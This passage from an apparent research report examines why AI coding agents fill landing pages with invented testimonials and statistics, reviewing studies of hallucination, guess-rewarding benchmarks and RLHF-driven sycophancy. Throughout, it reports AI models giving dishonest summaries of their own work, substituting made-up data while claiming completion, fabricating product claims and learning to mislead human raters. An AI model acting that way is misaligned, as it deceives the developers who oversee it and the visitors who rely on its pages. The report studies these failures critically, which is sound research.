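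An earlier card appears to show a much larger improvement on a narrower test. According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), a company blog post about that card, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave dishonest code summaries 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. These rates depend heavily on how much pressure the test puts on the model to give a false answer. They are therefore useful for comparing models on the same test, but not for estimating how often a model makes false claims in ordinary coding sessions, and even less so on landing pages.

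Honesty on one task also doesn't guarantee honesty on another. The MASK benchmark asks a model neutral questions to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Sonnet 4.6 scored 89.1% on MASK. If both summaries are right, Sonnet 4.6 was dishonest in about two-thirds of its code summaries despite being honest in roughly nine out of ten MASK scenarios.

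Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 comply more often than other recent Claude models when a system prompt instructs them to assert something they know is false and they judge the falsehood to be low-harm. A system prompt is a set of standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, and users of the resulting product usually don't see it.

This weakness could easily affect marketing copy. Suppose a company that runs a website builder uses the system prompt to tell the model to present every product as popular and well established. The model has just built an invoicing tool and has good evidence that nobody uses it yet. It may still write "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" because it may treat this claim as harmless compared with the malware requests it has to refuse. But the claim could harm a business that relies on it and moves its billing to an untested tool. The developer could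 receive an accurate report of the work while visitors to the site read false claims. However, Anthropic's result concerns falsehoods that someone requests, so it doesn't show how often the model invents customers without being asked.

The same model also declines to answer factual questions from memory less often than Mythos 5, and gives both more right answers and more wrong ones. This is relevant to unrequested claims. Some guesses at factual questions are correct, but when a page has space for a testimonial and the product has no customers, the model can only be accurate by leaving the space empty.

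These results go out of date quickly. Anthropic released the next version in November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Companies also change their tests, so a difference between two system cards may come from the test as well as the model. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI (2026) updated some of the alignment evaluations in its system card for GPT-6 Astra and added the model's results on the new versions.

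### From work reports to public pages

The findings on work reports apply best to capability claims in READMEs and changelogs, because this text describes the same work and agents often write it soon after the code. An agent that wrongly tells the developer that a database migration covers every table will probably repeat the claim in the documentation.

The findings apply less well to claims about customers, testimonials and audits, because these, unlike test results, usually leave no record in the repository. Yang and colleagues' labelling rules leave a claim unresolved when the evidence is unavailable, so someone who applied them to the invoicing page might have to leave "Trusted by 10,000+ teams" unresolved. A study that used these rules would then undercount the claims that are easiest to invent.

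Fabrication doesn't depend on whether a claim is true, so a researcher could check for it by searching the full session transcript for the claim's source. Collections such as SWE-chat could support such a study if they include enough sessions in which agents wrote public-facing content.

The missing record also makes errors harder to correct. In the cases that Yang and colleagues traced, a developer who doubted a report could challenge the agent and have it look again. Resolving the problem took an average of 4.3 more user turns and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time. A visitor who doubts a claim on a landing page can't question the agent or cite its log.

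The share of landing pages with an invented claim could therefore be well above 37%, because an agent has no log to consult about customers and such pages usually include social proof. It could also be well below 37%, because some developers supply real facts about their product and others delete the inventions before publishing. Agents mostly erred by making their work look better than it was, even when writing to the person best able to catch the errors, and they are unlikely to be more modest on a page meant to sell the product.

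## Why does an agent fill a page with facts nobody gave it?

If the developer of the invoicing tool types only "build a professional landing page", the agent can put Sarah Chen on that page without intending to deceive anyone. It has learned what such pages usually contain and has no information about customers, and those two conditions are probably enough.

### From the request to the testimonial

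The agent normally starts by reading the repository. It can work out from the code what the tool does, which gives it material for a headline and a list of features. The word "professional" narrows down the kind of page. Language models have learned from a great many pages that sell business software, which tend to show a row of customer logos, a few statistics, testimonials and prices, in that order.

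Next, the agent lays out these sections in code. A testimonials section typically repeats one card for each customer, with fields for the quotation, name, job title and company. Three cards make twelve fields, and the repository contains nothing to put in them. An empty field would leave a visible gap in the page.

The model then fills the fields the way it writes everything else, by repeatedly adding text that is probable given what comes before. After the label for a customer's name, the most probable text is a name. A note that the product has no customers is very improbable there, because companies without testimonials usually leave the section out. It is therefore easiest for the agent to be honest earlier, when it chooses which sections to include.

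0x41414141 gives much the same explanation for the Mayasura page: "It isn't lying; it is just pattern-matching." This is a developer's inference from the finished page, but experiments offer some support for it. Chen and colleagues asked four models for 15 parts of an online shop, in prompts that were otherwise identical. All 72 banners for current deals contained a deceptive design, compared with 5.6% of search panels. The researchers counted deceptive designs, not false claims, but they had supplied no deals, so the models had to invent the deals as well.

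Social proof was rare in the same experiment, although it is common on shopping sites that people design. This is consistent with the template explanation, because the list of parts doesn't include a testimonials section.

The purpose of the page matters as well as its layout. Krauß and colleagues had 20 people use ChatGPT to build a product page or a checkout page for a fictitious sneaker company. None of the first versions had testimonials. The participants then asked ChatGPT twice, in neutral words, to increase sales or newsletter sign-ups, and the researchers counted 11 uses of endorsements or testimonials in the final versions. ChatGPT added "Over 10,000 units sold!" to one page and explained that people are often guided by what others buy. A landing page exists to sell, so a developer who asks for one is implicitly making the same request that led ChatGPT to add testimonials.

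Some of the pages that models are trained on already contain invented claims. *Dark Patterns at Scale*, for example, describes fake orders generated by plugins on shopping sites. The training text from such sites includes only the sales messages, with nothing to distinguish the real ones from the fake ones.

### Why the inventions are so specific

The agent's inventions are precise because the real pages it imitates are precise, whereas an honest writer who doesn't know a number tends to be vague. Vaguer praise would be closer to the truth, but it would fit a testimonial card badly. The Mayasura page attributed its praise to "Sarah Chen, Brand Manager at Elevate Creative", and 0x41414141 noticed that its statistics used round numbers, as real ones do.

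An agent also invents facts because its model will write a specific detail even when it only weakly prefers that detail to the alternatives. Suppose the model spreads its probability evenly over 100 possible names for the customer. Each name has only a 1% chance, but the model is certain to write one, and readers can't tell it from a name copied from a customer database. In practice the probabilities are less even, which is why the same names recur on unrelated sites. Similarly, "10,000+" may have been only slightly more likely than "5,000+".

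### Tests that reward guessing

After a model has learned to imitate text, developers train it further, and this later training could teach it to leave a blank when it lacks a fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why the training often doesn't do this.

Kalai and colleagues begin their argument with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work them out from similar facts and has to have seen them. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage, even if the text contains no errors. The customer count of a tool that someone finished this morning doesn't appear in the training text at all.

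A model could avoid such errors by answering "I don't know". Most tests discourage this because they award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten widely used benchmarks they examined grade this way. One of the nine is SWE-bench, which runs tests on coding models' solutions to real software problems.

Guessing raises a model's score on a test that doesn't penalize wrong answers. Suppose two models take one with 100 questions. Both know 60 of the answers and have a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The first model says it doesn't know the other 40 and scores 60. The second model guesses all 40, gets about ten right, and scores about 70, but it also makes about 30 false statements. A company that keeps whichever model scores higher will keep the one that guesses.

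Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer. If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. A model does best by guessing when it is more confident than the threshold and by abstaining otherwise. The same two models would now score as follows.

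| Confidence threshold | Points lost per wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −200 |

(The paper gives the penalty for the 75% threshold as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

### A landing page has no answer key

The argument fits a landing page less well than an exam, and taken literally it gives the agent no reason to invent Sarah Chen. The only reason to guess on an exam is that the guess might be right, but a customer testimonial can't be right when the product has no customers. If graders checked every statement on the page against the developer's records, her testimonial would earn nothing, the same as a blank, and would lose points under any penalty for wrong answers.

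Inventing a customer to quote helps the agent's score only if the grader checks something other than truth. Suppose a grader awards one point for each of five standard landing-page sections, including testimonials. A page with invented testimonials gets five points, and an honest page that omits them gets four. An automated test that looks for a testimonials section would have the same effect. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training on people's ratings, where a preference for confident answers can favour detailed fabrications.

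Kalai and colleagues describe language models as always being in "test-taking" mode, and a model that has learned never to leave a test answer blank might also fill blanks on a web page with invented facts. This is plausible, but their paper doesn't test it. Their examples are mostly single factual questions, and they count a longer text with several falsehoods as a single error. They also set aside errors that depend on information missing from the prompt, which would include an invented customer count when only the developer knows the real one.

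One part of the argument does transfer easily. The obvious way to handle the twelve empty fields is to ask the developer, "Do you have any customers yet?" But on a test with all-or-nothing grading, a request for clarification scores the same as a wrong answer, so training aimed at such tests doesn't reward a model for asking.

### How sample data gets onto the live page

Invented data is also normal in programming. Programmers routinely use mocks, which stand in for parts of a system that would be slow or awkward to run in a test. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 36% of the changes agents made to tests added mocks, compared with 26% of the changes made by others. Some projects ask agents to use mocks. For example, Home Assistant, an open-source home automation project, instructs coding agents to use "realistic JSON data" in place of outside services.

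Realistic made-up data is good practice in a test because customers never see it. But sample testimonials are in the same file as the page's layout, so publishing the page also publishes them.

Ready-made templates come with sample content. Besides the Framer template with an Elena Vasquez, Brzozowski and Chung found a landing page template on Rocket.new that paired similar names with stock photographs. They think AI tools helped write both templates. If so, an agent or a person who starts from one of them may publish a page featuring a customer that a different model invented months earlier.

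When several agents share the work, one agent's filler can become another's source. Suppose one sub-agent writes "10,000+ teams" into a data file to test a counter, and a second sub-agent reads the file and puts the number in the headline. The second sub-agent had a source, so by this report's definition it hasn't fabricated anything. But the system has still invented the number, which now looks better supported because it appears in two places.

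Errors spread in similar ways in the conversations that Yang and colleagues studied. In the silent audio case, according to a delegated assessment, one component *might* not have been receiving a signal, but the main agent stated as fact in its final report that the component carried no audio. The to-do list miscount also reached a project file called STATE.md, which the agent had to correct after the user questioned the number. An agent that resumes a project in a new session relies on such records and has no memory of how the earlier agent arrived at them.

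The developer could still catch the filler if the agent mentioned it at the end. Otherwise, the developer often has no reason to ask. *The Claude Code Problem No One Warns You About* relays an unnamed developer's complaint that Claude Code replaced data it could not fetch with made-up data and presented the work as complete. The app ran and displayed data, so the developer didn't notice the problem until something that depended on the data failed. This account is second-hand and doesn't establish how often Claude Code did this. A failure like this is even less likely to expose invented marketing claims, because no other part of the software depends on them.

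Reading the text closely may not help much either. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) compared 25 real Amazon reviews with 25 written by a language model and concluded that neither people nor machines could tell them apart. The generated reviews were longer on average (66 words against 36), but with so few reviews the difference was not statistically significant.

Unlike other readers, a developer knows whether the product has customers, but people looking at a new page tend to check other things. In the sneaker experiment, 17 of the 20 participants were satisfied or very satisfied with their pages, and they mostly talked about appearance and whether the code worked. Only four raised concerns about fake reviews or pressure on customers, and they did so when Krauß and colleagues asked them directly about morality. The shop was fictitious, though, so the participants had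 no real customers to compare with the page.

### A misunderstood mock-up or a disregard for truth?

The charitable reading is that the agent misunderstood the job. Designers often fill early drafts with made-up content, and a developer who asks for a landing page before launch may want that. On this reading, the agent produced a good mock-up for someone who wanted a finished page. The harsher reading is that the agent wrote whatever suited the page, whether or not it was true. This is close to Frankfurt's bullshit, or at least to the soft kind.

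Some of ChatGPT's replies in the sneaker experiment support the charitable reading, because they presented the content as provisional. One told the participant to adjust the review text "to reflect actual customer feedback if available", and another suggested advertising loyalty points "even if imaginary for now". Researchers' instructions can also push a model towards realistic filler. Chen and colleagues told their models to write the text for each component and not to use "general placeholder text", so invented copy was partly what they had asked for.

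A designer who hands over a mock-up normally tells the client which parts are filler, but Krauß and colleagues found no such warning or remark in 16 of the 20 sneaker conversations. Even the advice about customer feedback is ambiguous, because "if available" seems to allow the fake review to stay when there is no feedback.

Models also invent facts when the request is clearly not for a mock-up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. This is one question to a model from 2024 or 2025, so it is weak evidence about current agents, but it shows that clearly asking for the truth does not always prevent invention.

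An experiment could separate the two readings. A researcher would give an agent a repository that shows the product has no customers, for instance in a note that this is the first release. Some runs would ask for a mock-up to review the layout, some for "a landing page", and some for a page to publish today. The researcher would then count the unsourced claims and record whether the agent labelled them on the page or mentioned them in its summary. If the agent invents claims because it misunderstands the job, unlabelled inventions should nearly disappear from the pages meant for publication. If truth makes no difference to what it writes, they should be about as common there as in the mock-ups.

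A drop would not be conclusive, since the words "publish today" might just make the agent more careful. The researcher could therefore ask the agent after each run which statements on the page are real. Because a sycophantic model might call anything the user seems to doubt invented, the repository should also contain one genuine testimonial from a trial user. If the agent said that Sarah Chen's testimonial was invented and the trial user's was real, it was able to tell them apart, and ignorance could not explain why it had published both.

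Both readings could be correct for a page built by several sub-agents. One sub-agent might write Sarah Chen's quotation as sample data for a layout, and another might publish it without checking whether she exists.

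## Does training on human approval make the problem worse?

A model that has learned what landing pages look like will put invented testimonials on some of them. Further training can make it do this more or less often, depending on what the training rewards. Developers often reward answers that people like, and experiments with small models suggest that this can make unsupported claims far more common when raters can't check them. Those experiments involved shop assistants and sales pitches, so the effect on coding agents that write landing pages is less certain.

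### How an invented customer earns a higher score

RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually has three steps. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. Finally, they adjust the original model so that its answers score highly with the reward model. Raters may well prefer true answers, but only when they can tell which ones are true.

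Suppose raters compare two landing pages for the invoicing tool that are identical except that one includes Sarah Chen's testimonial. The testimonial makes the page look more finished and the product seem more trustworthy, but the raters don't know the developer and can't look up the customers. If they tend to choose the page with the testimonial, the reward model learns to score pages with testimonials higher, whether or not the customers exist.

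Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a model trains on a biased reward. In an idealized form of RLHF, the probability that the model writes a particular page changes in proportion to its reward:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(*βr*)

Here *r* is the page's reward and *β* is the strength of the training. As a made-up example, suppose the model originally puts testimonials on 30% of its pages, and that testimonials always change a page's score by one point.

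| Strength of training (*β*) | Pages with testimonials, if they add a point | Pages with testimonials, if they cost a point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 54% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 5% |

Training on human approval can make testimonials much more common or nearly eliminate them, depending on whether they raise or lower the reward. It can't introduce them, because a page that had zero probability before this training still has zero probability afterward. On this account, the model first learns to write testimonials from the pages it imitates, and training on approval then makes them more frequent.

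Shapira and colleagues also tested whether publicly available reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others.

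The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most questions, but these questions had known answers. A reward model can learn from its training data that a popular belief is wrong, but that data contains nothing about whether an invoicing tool finished this morning has customers.

### Early studies of sycophancy

Research on this problem began with models that agree with their users too readily. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness. Other things being equal, people were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's views, and such a match was one of the best predictors of their choices. They also tended to favour truthful answers. When the researchers optimized answers against a reward model, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

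An invented testimonial doesn't agree with anything the developer has said, so it is sycophantic only in the loose sense that it gives the developer an impressive page. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is a closer precedent because it is about convincing people that bad work is good. The researchers trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, then had people judge the results under time limits.

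Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run their own tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly written a few simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests available. After training, the share of its programs that the students approved rose by 14.3 percentage points, although the share that were correct barely changed. The students' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%. The model had learned to write programs that passed simple tests and had fewer of the mistakes people usually look for, but were harder to read. The question-answering model sometimes fabricated evidence for its wrong answers.

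More time or better tests would have helped these students, because a program's faults can be found by examining and testing it. But a person rating a landing page can't tell from the page alone whether Sarah Chen exists, however long they study it.

### A shop assistant that says yes

A simulated shop provides the clearest evidence that approval can reward unsupported claims about products. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang and colleagues gave a chatbot a table of three products with eight features each. The customer could see only the prices and had to ask the chatbot about anything else. In each conversation, the customer wanted a particular feature, such as a quick-start button on a microwave.

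The researchers created three versions of 1,200 such scenarios. The table showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked it, or did not specify either way. They then compared how often the model Llama-3-8b claimed, before and after RLHF, that the product had the feature.

| What the table said about the feature | Claimed the product had it, before RLHF | Claimed the product had it, after RLHF |
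|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The "not specified" row is closest to the situation of an agent that has to write about customers without any customer data. In these cases, the model answered "I don't know" 62.3% of the time before RLHF and only 9.7% afterwards. An agent whose repository contains a "first release" note has evidence that there are no customers, so its situation is closer to the bottom row. A second model, Llama-2-7b, changed in much the same way, from 22.3% to 79.1% when the feature was unspecified and from 18.8% to 70.9% when it was absent.

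Liang and colleagues conclude that RLHF increased deception more when the truth was unknown. That is right in percentage points, since the rate rose by 64 points in the "not specified" cases and 56 in the "absent" cases. But the rate rose almost sixfold when the feature was absent, compared with fourfold when it was not specified. Access to the correct answer gave only limited protection against deception.

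In one of the published conversations, the chatbot invented social proof. A customer asked for a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, and the table didn't specify the cheapest model's filter type. After RLHF, the chatbot recommended that model and added that "it's a popular choice among our customers". The table had no data on popularity, and the customer hadn't asked about it. The researchers use this conversation to illustrate misleading omissions and don't count how often the model made up claims about popularity, so it shows only that the behaviour can occur.

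The people in this experiment were also simulated. The trained models came from an earlier paper, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), in which a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, chose a product and then decided which of two conversations it preferred, without first finding out whether the product had the required feature. As training went on, satisfaction rose while the value of the purchases fell. The researchers scored buying nothing as 0 and buying a product without the required feature as −1. The average score fell below zero, so customers would, on average, have been better off buying nothing.

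In the same paper, when the simulated customers learned how their purchase had turned out before giving their preference, training increased the value of the purchases instead. The shop and the models were the same, which suggests that the false claims came from rewarding approval before anyone could check them, rather than from rewarding approval itself. Someone who rates a landing page as soon as it appears is in the same position as the customers who gave their preference before learning the outcome.

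Unverified claims rose by 55.6% in the shop, but by only 9.4% on a broader set of scenarios with 100 kinds of AI assistant and by 4.2% on political questions. An AI judge identified these claims. It agreed with the majority of human raters 90% of the time in a check, although the raters often disagreed with each other. The figures in the table above depend less on such judgments, because the judge only had to decide whether the chatbot had said that a product had a feature.

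### Measuring indifference to truth

A model might make more false claims because training has confused it about the facts. To separate confusion from indifference, Liang and colleagues asked the model directly whether each product had the feature and recorded the probability it gave to "yes". They treated this probability as the model's belief and compared it with what the model told the customer. The Bullshit Index is

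BI = 1 − |*r*|,

where *r* is the correlation between the model's belief in each statement and whether it claims that the statement is true. An index near 0 means that the claims closely follow the beliefs, and an index near 1 means that they have almost nothing to do with them.

Take four statements that a model believes with probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1. If it asserts the first two and denies the others, its average belief is 0.85 for the statements it asserts and 0.15 for those it denies. The difference is 0.7, and the standard deviation of the four beliefs is about 0.354. Since the model asserts half of the statements, the correlation is

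*r* = (0.7 / 0.354) × √(0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.99,

and the index is about 0.01. Other choices give quite different results.

| Statements the model asserts | Correlation | Bullshit Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Lying |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Indifferent |
| All four | Undefined | Undefined | None possible |

A liar gets the same low index as an honest speaker, and only the sign of the correlation tells them apart.

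After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285, more than a quarter of the scale. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting what it knew about the products, but not much more confused about them. They measured belief by the probability of a one-word answer, which may not capture everything a model represents about a product.

The last row of the table is a problem for applying the index to landing pages. Landing pages normally contain only assertions and no denials, so there is no variation to correlate with belief. A researcher could get around this by also counting claims the agent considered and left out, but someone would have to decide which claims belong on that list.

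The index can also be hard to interpret when a model's beliefs vary little. On scenarios about products with known faults, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o scored 0.987, which would normally indicate almost complete indifference. The test included only true statements about faults, and the models had received that information, so they may have believed nearly all of the statements. That would leave too little variation for a correlation to appear, even if the models were not indifferent.

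### Sales pitches for simulated buyers

Writing a landing page is more like writing a sales pitch than answering a customer's question. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, to write pitches for electronics sold on Amazon. They instructed the models to encourage people to buy each product while staying true to its description. They trained the models on 1,024 products and tested them on a different 1,024.

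During training, a model wrote competing pitches for the same product. GPT-4o-mini used short biographies to play 20 buyers, who each chose a pitch and explained why. One training method, rejection fine-tuning, taught the model to imitate the winning pitches. The other, text feedback, also taught it to predict the buyers' comments. After training, GPT-4o looked for pitches that misrepresented the product.

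| Model and training method | Sales gain (points above an even split with the untrained model) | Misrepresentation before | Misrepresentation after | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.26 | 2.28% | 2.41% | 5.7% |
| Llama, text feedback | 5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | 14.0% |
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 0.08 | 0.91% | 1.43% | 57.1% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | 39.6% |

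The paper's abstract reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but according to its tables, the two figures come from different training methods. Rejection fine-tuning raised Llama's sales by 6.3 points and its misrepresentation by 5.7%. Text feedback produced the 14.0% rise, with a slightly smaller sales gain.

The relative increases also reflect small changes in the number of flagged pitches. Llama's 14.0% increase is about three more pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and the percentages for Llama correspond to 18, 26 and 26 flagged pitches before training and 28, 26 and 26 after text feedback. The whole increase therefore depends on one low count before training and one slightly high count after it. Qwen's increase with rejection fine-tuning is more consistent across the three checks, but it is only from about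 nine pitches to about 15, and a different set of products might have given a different result.

Qwen's results don't fit the idea of a trade-off between honesty and sales very well either. Its pitches became more deceptive, but its sales barely changed. El and Zou repeated the experiment with buyers described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. This time, Qwen gained 7.75 points with text feedback, but misrepresentation rose by only 6%.

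Misrepresentation rose in all eight comparisons across the two groups of buyers, which is the better argument for the paper's conclusion. The largest absolute rise, from 2.44% to 3.58%, was for Llama with text feedback and the second group. The comparisons share their starting points, so they are not independent, but they still make it more likely than not that this kind of training increases deception a little.

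In one example, the untrained model wrote a pitch for a Garmin watch case without mentioning what it was made of. After rejection fine-tuning, the pitch referred to "high-quality materials", and after text feedback it described the case as "soft and flexible silicone". The product description did not mention silicone, so the claim is a fabrication even if the case is made of it.

El and Zou looked specifically for invented numbers only in campaign speeches and social media posts, using GPT-4o to flag any figure that was not in the source text. With the first group of simulated readers, text feedback increased the share of Qwen's posts with such figures from 1.66% to 4.79%, but reduced Llama's from 7.78% to 5.53%. In campaign speeches, both models invented more numbers after training for the first group of voters, but with the second group there was no change on average. It is therefore hard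 to predict from this study whether training on approval would make an agent more likely to write "10,000+ teams".

Thirty-eight real people also compared descriptions of 49 products. They preferred those from Llama trained with text feedback 520 times and those from the untrained model 405 times. The calculated odds of this happening by chance are below one in a thousand, but that somewhat overstates the certainty because the calculation treats the 925 choices as independent, when each person made about 24 of them. The margin is close to the one in the simulation, which partly answers the objection that the simulated buyers weren't real.

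GPT-4o judged that only 2.60% of this model's pitches misrepresented the product, so most of the winning pitches must have been more persuasive for other reasons. The result therefore does not mean that people preferred the deceptive pitches. Participants also had no particular reason to notice the false ones, since they were asked which description would make them more likely to buy.

### Why the two experiments differ so much

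False claims reached 84.5% in the simulated shop but stayed below 4% in the sales pitches, probably mainly because the shop chatbot had less choice about what to discuss. A customer asked it about one feature, and it had to answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Only "yes" was likely to please the customer. The pitch writer had a full product description and could leave out anything the description didn't cover.

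The measurements also differ, because GPT-4o's task was to judge whether a pitch recommended, justified or played down unfair or deceptive practices, which is not quite the same as checking whether every detail had a source. It agreed with human labels on 18 of 20 sample pitches, but it could easily miss a plausible invented material. The true share of pitches with an unsupported detail may therefore be higher than the reported rates.

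An agent writing a landing page can mostly choose what to write about, as the pitch writer can, but when it writes the testimonials section, its position is closer to the chatbot's. Approval training is likely to do more damage in the testimonials than in the list of features.

### Do people really prefer agreeable answers?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026), a paper from Meta, provides the strongest evidence against blaming human ratings. It separates appropriate from inappropriate agreement. Counting all agreement as sycophancy exaggerates the problem, because a model should agree with correct statements.

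In three collections of human ratings, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the alternative more often than it was less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in a collection from paid raters, 8.6 in votes by users of the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from five countries designed to represent diverse values. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The preference for agreement was often strongest when the user was right.

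There were exceptions when users made invalid moral claims or misjudged a conflict with someone. In these cases, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4%, while raters in Community Alignment slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the effect of approval depends on who gives it and what they think they are judging.

A weak preference can still have a noticeable effect if training optimizes for it strongly enough, as the example with testimonials showed. But these findings make it less plausible that human raters teach models to flatter people in general. They are less relevant to invented customers, because the researchers measured agreement with something the user had said. The customer in Liang and colleagues' shop made no claim about the vacuum cleaner, and the developer of the invoicing tool made none about Sarah Chen.

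Developers can also replace human raters with AI judges that follow written criteria, but these judges may introduce a bias of their own. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to lead an AI judge to reward agreement. They then trained a small model under judges that emphasized these values and under judges that played them down. Inappropriate agreement was 2.95 percentage points higher when the judges emphasized the values. When the researchers chose values at random, emphasizing them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it. Similarly, a judge instructed to reward pages that look "professional" or "credible" might favour invented customer logos, but this experiment did not test that.

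### What people see when they rate a website

*Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) presents 6,858 votes from Code Arena, where users enter a request, receive websites from two unnamed AI models and vote for the one they prefer. The websites include brand sites and pages for consumer products. The paper includes only votes from people who spent between one and ten minutes using the sites.

People voting on websites built by AI models have enough time to find a broken menu but not to investigate a testimonial. If a voter made up the product to try out the models, no facts contradict an invented customer, and the customer simply makes the page look more complete. Developers could use such votes to train a reward model, as Wen and colleagues did with votes on chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena.

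More careful voting would not solve this problem. For *WebCraftBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-built web applications, six additional annotators reviewed and corrected the votes from 200 sessions to remove "irresponsible" ones. A careful annotator can tell that a voter overlooked a dead button, but can't check the product's customer records any more than the voter could. Voters may also undervalue qualities they can't easily see. *ArtifactsBench* (2025) ranked OpenAI's o3-mini slightly higher than human voters did and suggests that people gave too little weight to the robustness and speed of its code.

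Some training rewards appearance directly. *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (2025) trained AesCoder, a web-design model, with a reward based partly on how its pages look in screenshots. An AI judge comparing two pages is instructed to look at images of both and give up to 30 points for aesthetics and readability. Good design deserves a reward, but a judge can't tell from a screenshot whether a customer shown on the page is real or invented.

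Evaluators can judge content before appearance and still miss fabrication. In *WebCoder* (2026), experienced front-end developers compared web pages by checking first whether the required content was there and the functions worked, and only then considering visual quality. This is a sensible way to judge whether a model followed instructions, but invented testimonials would pass this check.

These examples show that training on human approval could reward invented claims in web design, but not that it has. To test this directly, researchers could have a web-design model build pages for the same products before and after such training, using products that have no customers yet, and count the unsourced claims.

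### Larger models and later training

The main experiments used models with around eight billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns), which is small by current standards. A larger model may be better at recognizing that it lacks a source, but it may also be better at writing a claim that raters will believe. Knowing a model's size isn't enough to tell which effect is stronger.

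Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen offer some evidence about newer models in *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026). They had AI agents bargain over cheap goods such as rice and soap while an AI judge rated the agents' honesty from 0 (outright lies) through 2 (withholding information without lying) to 4 (helpful even against their own interest). All five models tested without further training averaged below 2, including Claude Opus 4.7 at 1.11 and GPT-5.5 at about 1.36. In one published negotiation, Opus 4.7 played a seller and overstated its lowest acceptable price by about a dollar.

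The researchers then trained the small model Qwen3-8B to maximize its profit. Its honesty fell by up to 0.72 points when it played the seller, although nothing in the reward encouraged deception. This supports the general concern that optimizing for an outcome can reduce honesty as a side effect. It is weaker evidence that training on approval does the same, because profit is a different reward and people often expect some bluffing when they bargain. It is also unclear which part of the larger models' training caused their low scores.

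A conflict of interest can increase unsupported claims without additional training. When Liang and colleagues told AI assistants to serve both a user and an institution with its own interests, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made considerably more unverified claims. A coding agent writing a landing page is in a similar position, because it works for the developer but visitors rely on what it writes.

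Developers have also become more aware of the risks of rewarding approval. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after the model became excessively flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Shapira and colleagues cite an OpenAI account that attributes this kind of change to giving short-term preferences too much weight in training. The problem therefore affected a widely used commercial model, not just small experimental ones.

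Later training has probably weakened the effect, and Anthropic's recent models make fewer false claims about their own work. But companies can notice excessive flattery more easily than invented testimonials. Users see flattery in the conversation and can complain about it, whereas a company may record a session that produced an invented testimonial as a success because the developer liked the page.

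## What does the law require of claims on a website?

A business that publishes an invented testimonial is responsible for it, regardless of why the agent invented it. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, regulators can usually act against a false advertising claim without proving intent to deceive. The owner's knowledge matters more when a regulator also seeks a fine.

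### Deception without intent

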